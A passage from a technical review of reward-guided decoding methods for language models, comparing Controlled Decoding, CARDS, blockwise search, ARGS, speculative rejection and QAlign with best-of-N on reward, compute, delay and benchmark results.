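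Controlled Decoding, from Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, uses the average in the top row of the table. Its prefix scorer estimates a value function, the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest of the reply:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[r(x, y_{\le t}, z)\right]$$

Here z is the rest of the reply. The method then draws each next token with probability proportional to its reference probability times e^{wV}.

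Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. One follows an older method called FUDGE. They draw a reply from the reference model, score the finished reply, and train the scorer to predict that score from each of the reply's prefixes. A single reply's score is a noisy estimate of the average, but the errors cancel over many replies.

The other method, CD-Q, looks only one token ahead. If the next token is one of two, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the scorer currently values the resulting prefixes at 1 and −1, the training target for the present prefix is their weighted average, 0.4. At the end of a reply, the target is the actual reward, so accurate values gradually spread back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from stored replies that another model wrote, but it still needs the reference model's probabilities for each next token. In a test with reply length as the reward,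 Mudgal and colleagues found CD-Q's predictions much less noisy than those of the FUDGE version.

The value function scores an opening as if the rest of the reply will be unguided, but Controlled Decoding keeps guiding it. In the example with A and B, suppose a single later token decides whether a reply starting with B earns 0 or 2. With w = 1, Controlled Decoding would pick the better branch 88% of the time, for an average reward of 1.76, yet it values B at 1, the same as A. The method can therefore undervalue openings that leave room for later guidance to raise the reward.

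Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry training rule but change the data. They cut the preferred and rejected replies to the same length, repeat this for many lengths, and train the reward model to score the start of the preferred reply higher. Nobody compared these fragments, and a good reply can begin worse than a bad one. With enough data, however, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that the first came from the reply people preferred.

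This removes the arbitrary scores but doesn't recover the tilted distribution over whole replies. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token probability becomes proportional to a ratio of two different tilted distributions, for prefixes of two successive lengths. They accept this so that the method can run in reasonable time.

They also object that a value function is specific to one language model, so developers would have to retrain it for every new one. That is true in principle, but Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still worked well.

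A bigger worry is that a prefix scorer approximates a reward model, which itself only approximates human preferences. The reward model of Mudgal and colleagues picked the preferred reply 70.9% of the time on finished replies from a test set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two prefix scorers trained from it did so only about 63% of the time. Best-of-N can use the more accurate reward model directly to score replies.

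### Choosing among blocks of text

A longer block gives the scorer more text to judge. Mudgal and colleagues turn best-of-N into a blockwise procedure:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model.
2. Score the text so far with each continuation added.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score, discard the others and repeat until the reply ends.

Each choice among K blocks adds at most as much KL divergence as one round of best-of-K. For a reply of L tokens, the total is therefore at most

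$$\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

where the half-brackets round the number of blocks up. The table applies this to a 200-token reply with K = 4.

| Block length | Choices made | KL divergence in nats (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 1 | 0.6 |
| 50 tokens | 4 | 2.5 |
| 20 tokens | 10 | 6.4 |
| 5 tokens | 40 | 25.5 |

Ordinary best-of-N would need about 1,600 candidates for a bound of 6.4 nats. A small K can have a large effect because the selection is repeated. Mudgal et al. and Beirami et al. both report trade-offs similar to best-of-N's with as few as a tenth of the samples.

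The bound on KL divergence can be far too high for short blocks. A tuned model is often nearly certain of the next token, so four sampled one-token blocks will usually be identical, and choosing between them changes nothing. When Mudgal and colleagues shortened their blocks, the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence generally got worse. They used this bound for the divergence, so part of that decline may come from the bound being too high.

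Fixed-length blocks also often end in the middle of a phrase. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step and ends the segment when the entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy tends to be low within a phrase and higher at the start of a new one. A distribution with probabilities of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20 nats, while one with four equally likely tokens has 1.39 nats. CARDS also ends any segment that exceeds a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

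CARDS then applies a soft version of threshold resampling to the segment. It accepts a candidate segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r - \tau}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

where r is the reward of the text including the candidate and τ is the current threshold. With τ = 4 and β = 0.5, the method always accepts a candidate that scores 4 or more and accepts one that scores 3.5 about 37% of the time. If it rejects the candidate, it draws a new one from the same starting point. The threshold rises steadily through the reply towards a target reward, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

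Redrawing a reply one segment at a time can take far fewer tokens than redrawing the whole reply. Suppose a reply has ten segments of 20 tokens and each passes half the time, independently of the others. Redrawing whole replies until all ten segments pass would take 1,024 replies on average, or about 205,000 tokens. Redrawing one segment at a time would take two tries per segment on average, or 400 tokens in total. This helps only if a segment that passes leads to a good reply. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary reward model on fragments from LLaMA-7B, and its accuracy came closest to its accuracy on complete replies when they used entropy to decide where segments ended.

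Blockwise best-of-K and CARDS both treat the parts of a reply roughly alike. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) draws more candidates for the opening. For a reply of four blocks, it might draw six candidates for the first block, then three, two and one, which generates 12 blocks in total, the same as drawing three for each. The reasoning is that the opening often determines how the rest of the reply goes, for example whether it refuses a harmful request.

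Each extra candidate for a block adds less than the one before, so front-loading lowers the total gain when all blocks matter equally. If every block contributed an independent, normally distributed amount to the final reward, with a standard deviation of 1, the even schedule would gain 3.4 in total and the front-loaded one 2.7. The front-loaded schedule gains more only if the first block counts at least 2.7 times as much as each later one. In experiments by Quamar and colleagues, schedules that gave the opening more candidates beat even ones on tasks from harmlessness to maths. They expect other tasks to differ, such as code, where the final return statement may matter most.

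### Counting tokens and reward calls

Guided methods usually generate less text than best-of-N but call the reward model more often. The table shows both for a 200-token reply. The last two columns give the number of tokens the reward model processes, excluding the prompt.

| Method | Tokens generated | Reward calls | Reward-model tokens, with caching | Reward-model tokens, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
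| One top-p reply | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 3,200 | 16 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Token-level, k = 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 201,000 |
| Blocks of 20 tokens, K = 4 | 800 | 40 | 800 | 4,400 |

Caching means storing the reward model's calculations for text it has already processed. It works if the model is unidirectional, because the calculations for each token then depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a token leaves the earlier results valid. Deng and Raffel chose a unidirectional model for this reason, and in the example caching cuts the reward model's work by a factor of 100. A reward model that reads in both directions has to reprocess the whole text for every candidate.

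Processing a token takes more computation with a large model than with a small one. If the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the total computation, as a multiple of that for one top-p reply, is as follows.

| Method (with caching) | Reward model as large as the language model | Reward model one twentieth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 32 | 16.8 |
| Token-level, k = 10 | 11 | 1.5 |
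| Blocks of 20 tokens, K = 4 | 8 | 4.2 |

Token-level guidance takes the least compute of the options when the reward model is small, but not when it is large. Deng and Raffel's figures show the same pattern. With the smallest GPT-2 as the reward model, their method used 3.4 times as much compute as ordinary decoding for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. However, Gao and colleagues found that small reward models were the easiest to over-optimise.

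Published compute estimates can rest on an unstated assumption about caching. Rashid and colleagues calculate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 47% to the compute for Llama-2-7B when the reward model is about 20 times smaller, whereas best-of-10 adds 900%. They count one new token per candidate, which assumes that the reward model has cached the prefix. But their reward model in that experiment was a DeBERTa, which reads in both directions and would ordinarily have to process the whole prefix again. In the example above, losing the cache would raise the compute for token-level guidance from 1.5 times that of a plain reply to about 51 times.

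### Delay and memory

Total computation determines the electricity bill, but users mostly notice the delay. The 16 replies in best-of-16 don't depend on one another, so suitable hardware can generate them in parallel. Suppose that generating a token takes 20 milliseconds, a round of scoring takes 10 milliseconds, and all the alternatives run in parallel.

| Method | First text ready to show | Reply finished |
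|---|---|---|
| One top-p reply | 0.02 s | 4.0 s |
| Best-of-16 | 4.01 s | 4.0 s |
| Token-level, k = 10 | 0.03 s | 6.0 s |
| Blocks of 20 tokens, K = 4 | 0.41 s | 4.1 s |

Best-of-16 needs the most computation in this example but finishes two seconds before token-level guidance, which stops 200 times for scoring. Khanov and colleagues measured a similar slowdown. With k = 10 and a 2.7-billion-parameter model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long per reply as greedy decoding.

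Best-of-N's weakness is that the user sees nothing until every candidate is finished. For a chatbot that displays its reply as it writes, this wait may matter more than the total generation time. Blockwise selection can show each block as soon as it is selected. Mudgal and colleagues count this among its main advantages for long texts such as essays.

Methods that redraw after a rejection can't run fully in parallel. At these speeds, threshold resampling would take about 64 seconds if it needed 16 attempts, one after another. CARDS also redraws rejected segments one at a time, though a segment takes much less time to generate than a full reply. A developer could draw several attempts at once and use the first that passes, but this reduces the saving in computation.

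Parallel generation also takes memory, because the language model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished reply. Best-of-16 stores results for 3,200 tokens by the end. Blockwise selection with K = 4 stores results for only 260 in its final block, if the software keeps one copy of the 180 tokens that the candidates share. Token-level guidance needs little extra memory in the language model, but Deng and Raffel report that the reward model's memory use grows in proportion to k, which slows generation.

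Best-of-N needs more processors or more time once N replies no longer fit on one processor. According to Sun and colleagues, practical values of N lie between 4 and 128, but matching the best trained models may take an N of 1,000 or more.

### Cheaper versions of best-of-N

Speculative rejection, which Sun and colleagues introduced, uses memory that best-of-N leaves empty. Replies take little memory at first, so the method starts with far more candidates than memory could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished replies, discards a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest. It returns the highest-scoring finished reply.

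Suppose the memory holds 16,000 tokens, every reply is 200 tokens long, and the method discards half the replies each time.

| Replies in progress | Length when the stage ends | Tokens generated in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 16,000 |
| 400 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 200 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 160 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 200 (finished) | 2,000 |

The total is 42,000 tokens, about a quarter of the 160,000 that best-of-800 would need. Ordinary best-of-N could fit only 80 replies into the same memory. Sun and colleagues report that in their tests, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one.

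Speculative rejection depends on fragment scores, as guided decoding does, so it will sometimes discard the reply that would have won. If the eventual best reply has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four cuts in the example, it has only a 66% chance of surviving them all. Sun and colleagues calculate that a perfectly placed cut would have saved 85.5% of the tokens in their 1,000-reply example without losing the winner, but nobody can know in advance where to place it. Still, errors in fragment scores do less harm than in token-level guidance, because speculative rejection never changes the probability of a token and makes the final choice using the scores of finished replies. It also makes a large effective N practical, which has drawbacks as well as benefits when the reward model is flawed.

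Another way to save computation is to vary N, as threshold resampling with a cap already does by stopping at the first passing reply. A developer can also move draws between prompts. Suppose the rewards for replies have a standard deviation of 0.2 on one prompt and 1 on another. Sixteen draws for each prompt would raise the two rewards by a total of 2.12, while 4 draws for the first and 28 for the second would raise them by 2.22. The gain is only 5%, even with this large difference in spread. The savings are greater on prompts where all the replies are practically the same and one draw would be enough.

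Guided speculative inference, by Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, saves on the language model instead. A small draft model writes n versions of the next step in a piece of reasoning. The large model doesn't write anything at first. It only computes how probable each version is, which it can do for all the tokens at once. The method then corrects the reward r for the difference between the two models:

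$$\tilde r = r + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_S}$$

where π_B and π_S are the probabilities that the large and small models give to that step. It picks one version by soft best-of-N, with odds proportional to e^{βr̃}.

With β = 10 and two draft steps with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, the method would choose the first 73% of the time on reward alone. If the first step is half as likely under the large model as under the small one, and the second is twice as likely, the first one's chance falls to 40%. This correction offsets the small model's tendency to overproduce certain steps. If the corrected reward of the chosen step falls below a threshold, the large model generates n candidate steps of its own and the method chooses among those. Geuter and colleagues report up to 28% less delay.

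They also prove that, with enough drafts, the choice of a single step comes arbitrarily close to the large model's tilted distribution, even without the fallback. The number of drafts that guarantees this is

$$n \ge \frac{(\chi^2 + 1)\, e^{2\beta R} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

where R is the largest possible reward, ε is the acceptable KL divergence from the tilted distribution, and χ² measures how far the large model is from the small one. For R = 1, ε = 0.1 and χ² = 1, the guarantee takes 131 drafts at β = 1 but about 420,000 at β = 5. At practical values of n, the theorem covers only weak guidance.

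## How guided decoding has scored against the two baselines

Guided decoding has usually scored better than sampling without a reward. Comparisons with best-of-N are harder to interpret because researchers have set N anywhere from 2 to 4,096 and have held different things equal, such as the number of replies or the amount of computation. Several methods beat best-of-N by a wide margin on the reward that guides them, but by a narrow margin or not at all when another model compares the replies.

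### Wins over sampling without a reward

The guided method PPLM beat plain sampling in the early toxicity tests on GPT-2, but selecting among ordinary samples would have been a stronger baseline. At least one of PPLM's 10 continuations was toxic for 17% of non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carries the same risk, that is about 1.8% per continuation, compared with 2.6% for plain GPT-2. Drawing two ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the lower toxicity score would fail only when both are toxic, about 0.07% of the time, and would take 0.4 seconds instead of PPLM's 14. This estimate is too favorable to selection, because it assumes that the same scores are used to select and to judge the continuations, and it ignores prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text. Even so, PPLM's win over plain sampling doesn't show that steering the model was necessary.

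The best-known result for ARGS, the token-level method of Khanov and colleagues, is also an improvement over a baseline that uses no reward model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless conversation. They trained a reward model on the same dataset, and it picked the preferred reply in 74.6% of validation pairs. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The appendix also compares ARGS with top-k, top-p and contrastive search, a deterministic method that penalises repetition.

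| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence | ARGS wins or ties, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 64.3% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 5.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 54.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 5.12 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 55.3% |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 62.0% |
| ARGS, greedy version | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 | – |

Diversity measures how rarely a reply repeats short phrases, and coherence measures how close its meaning is to the prompt's. Top-p did better than ARGS on both.

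The 19.56% improvement has little meaning as a percentage, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink it to about 7%. ARGS leads greedy decoding by 1.14 points and top-p by 1.76. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its replies would be preferred roughly 76% of the time over greedy decoding's and 85% over top-p's.

ARGS had a smaller advantage when GPT-4 judged the responses. It scored lower against top-p than against greedy decoding, although the reward model rated top-p below greedy. The comparison used 300 prompts, so each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and ARGS's 55.3% against top-p is not clearly better than even. That figure also counts every tie as a full win. If 11% of the comparisons were ties, counting each as half a win would lower it to about 50%.

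As Khanov and colleagues raised w, the weight on the reward, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell, even though the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the replies. They suggest that a large weight favours short-term reward over the reply as a whole.

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with a model trained by PPO on another preference dataset. The two had similar average rewards (5.98 and 5.88), and GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good 72.3% of the time. The researchers did not test best-of-N, so their results can't separate the benefit of guidance from the benefit of having a reward model.

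### What later studies held equal

Later studies did include best-of-N. Li and colleagues tested CARDS, which redraws a reply one segment at a time, and Quamar and colleagues tested blockwise search that draws more candidates for the opening of a reply. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) steers a model token by token, using the changes that its own preference training made. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) introduces QAlign, which repeatedly rewrites the later part of a finished reply.

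| Study | Language models | Best-of-N baseline | Held equal | Judge other than the guiding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B | N = 20 | Nothing, but they report time and model calls | GPT-4, Claude 3 |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen 0.6B and 4B | N = 2 at p = 0.9, with some curves to N = 50 | Computation, for N = 2 | Stronger reward models, GPT-4, people |
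| Quamar and colleagues | Eight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters | N = 30 | Tokens generated | GPT-4.1 |
| Faria and Smith | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tülu3-8B-SFT | N up to 4,096, temperature 1.0 | Number of replies, with curves by computation | Mostly known answers |

The reward models also differ in size. Quamar and colleagues used one with 304 million parameters for harmlessness and one with 66 million for sentiment, whereas Faria and Smith used reward models about as large as the language model.

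### Preference tasks: CARDS, ARGS and best-of-20

Li and colleagues ran the comparison missing for ARGS. They used LLaMA-7B and reward-model checkpoints from the ARGS project, limited replies to 128 tokens, and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 to score each reply from 1 to 10. The table also includes threshold resampling and TreeBoN, a tree-search version of best-of-N.

| Method | Guiding reward | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Language-model calls | Reward calls | Minutes per 100 replies |
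|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 | – | – | – |
| Best-of-20 | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Threshold resampling | 7.68 | 5.79 | 6.62 | 2,554 | 20 | 224.3 |
| ARGS | 7.85 | 5.82 | 6.68 | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 7.89 | 6.05 | 6.98 | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

ARGS and best-of-20 were nearly equal in quality and time. ARGS could have used less compute, though, because its 5,120 reward calls correspond to 40 candidates per token, and Khanov and colleagues had found that 10 gave almost the same reward. CARDS beat best-of-20 on every score and took a third of the time.

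On LLaMA-7B, threshold resampling averaged 19.95 draws per prompt, which suggests that draws were capped at 20 and almost every prompt reached the cap. If so, the procedure was nearly the same as best-of-20, which would explain why their scores are so close. On Mistral-7B, it averaged 15.4 draws and took a quarter less time than best-of-20, and its GPT-4 score was slightly higher (7.49 against 7.45).

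The saving in time probably depends on how Li and colleagues ran best-of-N. Their figures imply about 55 milliseconds per model call for best-of-20 and 52 for CARDS, so they seem to have generated the 20 replies one after another. If one machine could generate all 20 at once at the same speed, they would take about 7 seconds plus scoring, compared with 45 seconds for a CARDS reply. The one-third figure is therefore a fair measure of computation but a poor guide to the delay on hardware that can generate 20 replies at once.

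CARDS is harder to run in parallel because segments of different replies end at different points. Li and colleagues tried a simple fix that ends the segments of all replies in a batch together. On Mistral-7B, generating four replies at a time instead of one lowered the average reward from 12.17 to 9.74 and the score GPT-4 gave from 7.66 to 7.48.

Mistral-7B also shows how far the guiding reward can run ahead of other judges.

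| Method, Mistral-7B | Guiding reward | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| Best-of-20 | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

On Mistral, CARDS leads best-of-20 by 4.9 points of reward, which would mean winning about 99% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 scored the two only 0.20 apart. On LLaMA-7B, a reward lead of just 0.65 came with a GPT-4 lead of 0.48, more than twice the gap on Mistral. Claude 3 scored best-of-20 below the unguided model.

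Guided decoding can also score lower than plain sampling. When Li and colleagues replaced LLaMA-7B's reward model with one of 3 billion parameters, the average score GPT-4 gave ARGS fell to 3.49, below the 5.26 for unguided LLaMA-7B in their main test. CARDS scored 5.48. ARGS may have scored lower partly because the language model and the reward model split text into tokens differently. Li and colleagues note that this makes ARGS worse, since adding one token for the language model may not add one for the reward model. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it passes only finished text to the reward model.

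Controlled Decoding also did well with pieces larger than a token, matching best-of-N's trade-off with as few as a tenth of the samples.

### Preference tasks: best-of-2 at equal computation

Alignment-aware decoding needs no separate reward model. It compares a language model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected replies without a reward model. At each step, it applies a min-p cut with a fraction of 0.1, then picks the remaining token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. This runs two models for every token, so Berdoz and colleagues had best-of-N generate two replies to match the compute.

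They trained the DPO model and the best-of-2 reward model (the "picker") on the same tenth of the preference data, so neither method had the common unfair advantage of better information. A stronger "oracle" reward model then scored the results. They trained the oracle on the full training split for four of the six datasets and used existing reward models for the other two, Skywork and Nectar.

Across the six datasets and four language models, the oracle preferred alignment-aware decoding to best-of-2 between 59% and 95% of the time. But best-of-2 is the weakest form of best-of-N, and even with a perfect picker it can't beat a single draw more than two thirds of the time. Berdoz and colleagues tried larger values of N on three datasets. On Skywork, best-of-N matched alignment-aware decoding at N = 4, with about twice the computation. On Argilla and Nectar, it still fell short at N = 50. The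 Argilla and Nectar results are stronger evidence for guidance than the wins over best-of-2, although they still depend on the oracle.

Other judges agreed with the oracle in some settings and contradicted it in others. The table shows how often each preferred alignment-aware decoding.

| Dataset and model | Judge | Against best-of-2 | Against greedy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3B | Oracle | 74% | 72% |
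| Skywork, Llama 3B | GPT-4 | 75% | 76% |
| Skywork, Llama 3B | People | 73.5% | 58.7% |
| Nectar, Qwen 0.6B | Oracle | 70% | 84% |
| Nectar, Qwen 0.6B | GPT-4 | 48% | 44% |
| Nectar, Qwen 4B | Oracle | 74% | 85% |
| Nectar, Qwen 4B | GPT-4 | 50% | 54% |

On Nectar with the Qwen models, guided decoding wins comfortably when scored by the oracle but ties or loses when judged by GPT-4, so relying on either judge alone would have been misleading.

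The human study suggests that best-of-2 is a weak baseline. In 502 comparisons by 40 people, it finished last of the five methods, behind greedy decoding from the DPO model and even from the model before DPO. Sampling at p = 0.9 probably lowered quality more than choosing the better of two samples could raise it. The oracle also scored best-of-2 below greedy DPO for Qwen 0.6B on Skywork, with averages of −5.18 and −3.73. Greedy DPO was therefore the stronger opponent in the human study, and guided decoding's 58.7% win rate against it is only just distinguishable from chance. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four opponents, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

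The best independent evidence comes from OLMo-2, a family of openly released models that already had matching versions from before and after DPO. With GPT-4-turbo judging replies to 805 prompts, alignment-aware decoding had a win rate against best-of-2 of 64.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 65.2% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Its win rates against greedy DPO were 71.5% and 75.2%, so best-of-2 was the stronger baseline here, unlike in the human study. Berdoz and colleagues limit their main claim to DPO models because results with PPO-trained models were mixed.

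### Moving the source of the candidates

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to best-of-N. It adds random noise to the vector from which the model computes its token scores, generates a batch of replies and scores them. It then shifts the average noise towards the noise that produced the high-scoring replies and generates the next batch. In the first round, each reply's influence on the shift equals its selection probability in soft best-of-N.

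After the last round, the method returns the highest-scoring reply from any round, so it is best-of-N with candidates that improve over the rounds. Kanai and colleagues show that it becomes equivalent to ordinary best-of-N in a limiting case. They report that it raises the reward faster than best-of-N for the same number of replies. It also beat RE-Control, an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal vectors using a value function trained on 349,000 prompts.

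The guided method wins at equal N, but it can take longer, because best-of-N can generate all its replies in parallel while each guided round has to wait for the previous round's scores. To reduce this disadvantage, Kanai and colleagues also ran small batches for several prompts at once, and report that this version can beat best-of-N over the same number of rounds.

The claim concerns the reward that the method maximises. A method that needs fewer samples to find high-scoring replies will also need fewer to find overrated ones, so its best number of samples may be smaller than best-of-N's. The penalty on moving the noise gives some protection, but it measures distance from greedy decoding with random noise, not from the model's ordinary sampling distribution.

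### Safety tasks

Li and colleagues also tested their models on requests the models should refuse, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaMA, AdvBench | LLaMA, SafeRLHF | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 100% | 96% | 71% | 85% |
| Best-of-20 | 95% | 93% | 67% | 88% |
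| Threshold resampling | 95% | 93% | 67% | 88% |
| ARGS | 96% | 94% | 67% | 90% |
| CARDS | 93% | 91% | 63% | 82% |

CARDS has the lowest rate in every column, but it beats best-of-20 by only 2 to 6 points, and with this many requests, any one of the four gaps could easily be due to chance. None of the methods made LLaMA-7B safe in practice, since it still complied with more than nine requests in ten under every method.

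The reward models may explain much of this. Unguided LLaMA-7B gave safe replies to 4% of the SafeRLHF attacks. If every attack had the same 4% chance of getting a safe reply, 56% of batches of 20 replies would contain at least one, yet best-of-20 returned a safe reply only 7% of the time. Either the safe replies were concentrated on a few attacks, or the reward model often scored a harmful reply above a safe one. On Mistral, SafeRLHF attacks succeeded more often with best-of-20 or ARGS than with no guidance.

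Quamar and colleagues found larger gains on harmlessness. They compared best-of-30 with front-loaded blockwise search on 300 prompts per dataset and measured how often each method beat the unguided model. The table averages their results over eight language models and includes two tasks unrelated to safety.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Front-loaded search | Lead in points (range over models) |
|---|---|---|---|
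| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 70.5% | 76.9% | 1.3 to 11.6 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 79.1% | 87.5% | 4.9 to 14.0 |
| IMDb, positive film reviews | 80.8% | 86.1% | 0.8 to 11.2 |
| GSM8K, maths | 55.1% | 64.4% | −2.6 to 23.6 |

The abstract's claim of improvements over 10% holds for some models on each task, but the average lead is between 5 and 9 points. Front-loaded search still did better in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

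Both percentages are win rates against the unguided model, so the two methods were not compared directly. They had the same budget of generated tokens, but blockwise search also scored the text after every block. This extra scoring added little compute with the small harmlessness model and more with the 7-billion-parameter model that scored the maths.

Best-of-30 would have won up to 96.8% of comparisons if its own reward model had judged them without ties. Its win rates were much lower with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which suggests that a better use of the reward, or a better reward model, could have raised them considerably. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the tests by Chittepu and colleagues, where best-of-N did better but was compared with token-level methods.

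### Reasoning tasks and majority voting

Front-loaded search had both its largest win and its only loss on maths. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, its win rate over the unguided model was 77.2%, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30. With Pythia-6.9B, the weakest model on this task, it did slightly worse than best-of-30, at 19.1% against 21.7%. Quamar and colleagues count only outright wins, so two equally bad answers count against the guided one. Pythia's low percentages therefore don't mean that either method made it worse.

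Voting can also serve as a baseline, but only for questions with a definite answer. Majority voting draws many replies and returns the most common final answer, without using a reward model. Weighted voting gives each reply a weight of e^{r/λ}, so that high-scoring replies count for more. Faria and Smith tested QAlign against both voting methods and best-of-N.

QAlign draws one reply from the reference model and then repeats three steps:

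1. Pick a position in the current reply uniformly at random and keep everything before it.
2. Let the reference model write a new ending from there.
3. Score the new reply and accept or reject it. After a rejection, the current reply stays in place.

If the current reply is y and the new one is y′, the probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)\right\}$$

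where |y| is the length in tokens. Take λ = 0.5 and a current reply with a reward of 1. A new reply of the same length with a reward of 0.5 has a 37% chance of acceptance. If it is also a quarter longer, the chance falls to 29%. The method always accepts a new reply that scores higher and is no longer than the old one.

The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. It compares how probable the two replies are under the tilted distribution, then corrects for how easily the procedure moves from one to the other:

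$$\frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} \times \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}$$

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current reply is y, and q(y | y′) is the probability of the reverse move. The sum Z, which is impossible to compute, cancels in the first fraction. Because the two replies share an opening, that fraction reduces to the exponential of the reward difference times the ratio of the probabilities of their endings. The second fraction contains the inverse of this ratio, since both endings were sampled from the reference model, so the two ratios cancel. The second fraction then contributes only a ratio of lengths, because a longer reply has more positions to restart from and so a smaller chance of restarting at any one of them.

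QAlign doesn't need token probabilities or scores for unfinished text. Unlike best-of-N, it reuses the openings of replies that scored well. With enough steps, its replies follow the tilted distribution. It then returns the most common answer among them or, for open-ended tasks, the reply that shares the most words with the others.

In the first experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model on right and wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and drew up to 4,096 solutions per problem. They chose λ so that QAlign accepted about half its proposals on GSM8K training problems. On the GSM8K test problems, best-of-N made fewer errors than QAlign over part of the range of computation. With more computation, best-of-N's error rate began to rise, while QAlign's kept falling. Majority voting improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

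The QAlign paper repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in math word problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable on these problems, and best-of-N and weighted voting did worse as a result. QAlign only matched plain majority voting, and needed a lot of computation to do so. This result is an exception to the abstract's claim of consistent improvements over both best-of-N and majority voting.

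The second experiment used Tülu3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, with a general reward model that its developers had trained on preferences. The table gives accuracy with 1,024 replies per question. The last column shows majority voting with the DPO version of the same model.

| Task | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
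| GSM8K | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 53.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

QAlign beat best-of-N by 13.6 points on average. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and uses no reward, beat best-of-N by 8.8 points, nearly two thirds of that lead. QAlign's lead over majority voting was 4.8 points. The DPO model with voting scored slightly higher than QAlign on three of the five tasks, but QAlign had the higher average because of its large leads on MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

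Best-of-1,024 was also a poor choice of N for this reward model. Faria and Smith report that best-of-N passed its peak with less computation here than in the first experiment. They also derive a formula showing that, for roughly normal rewards, best-of-N approximates a tilted distribution whose penalty λ shrinks as N grows. With a standard deviation of 1, λ is about 0.62 at N = 16 and 0.32 at N = 1,024. QAlign keeps λ fixed and uses additional steps to follow the same distribution more closely. At 1,024 replies, best-of-N may therefore rely on the reward model's errors much more than QAlign does, so comparing QAlign with best-of-N at its best N would be more informative.

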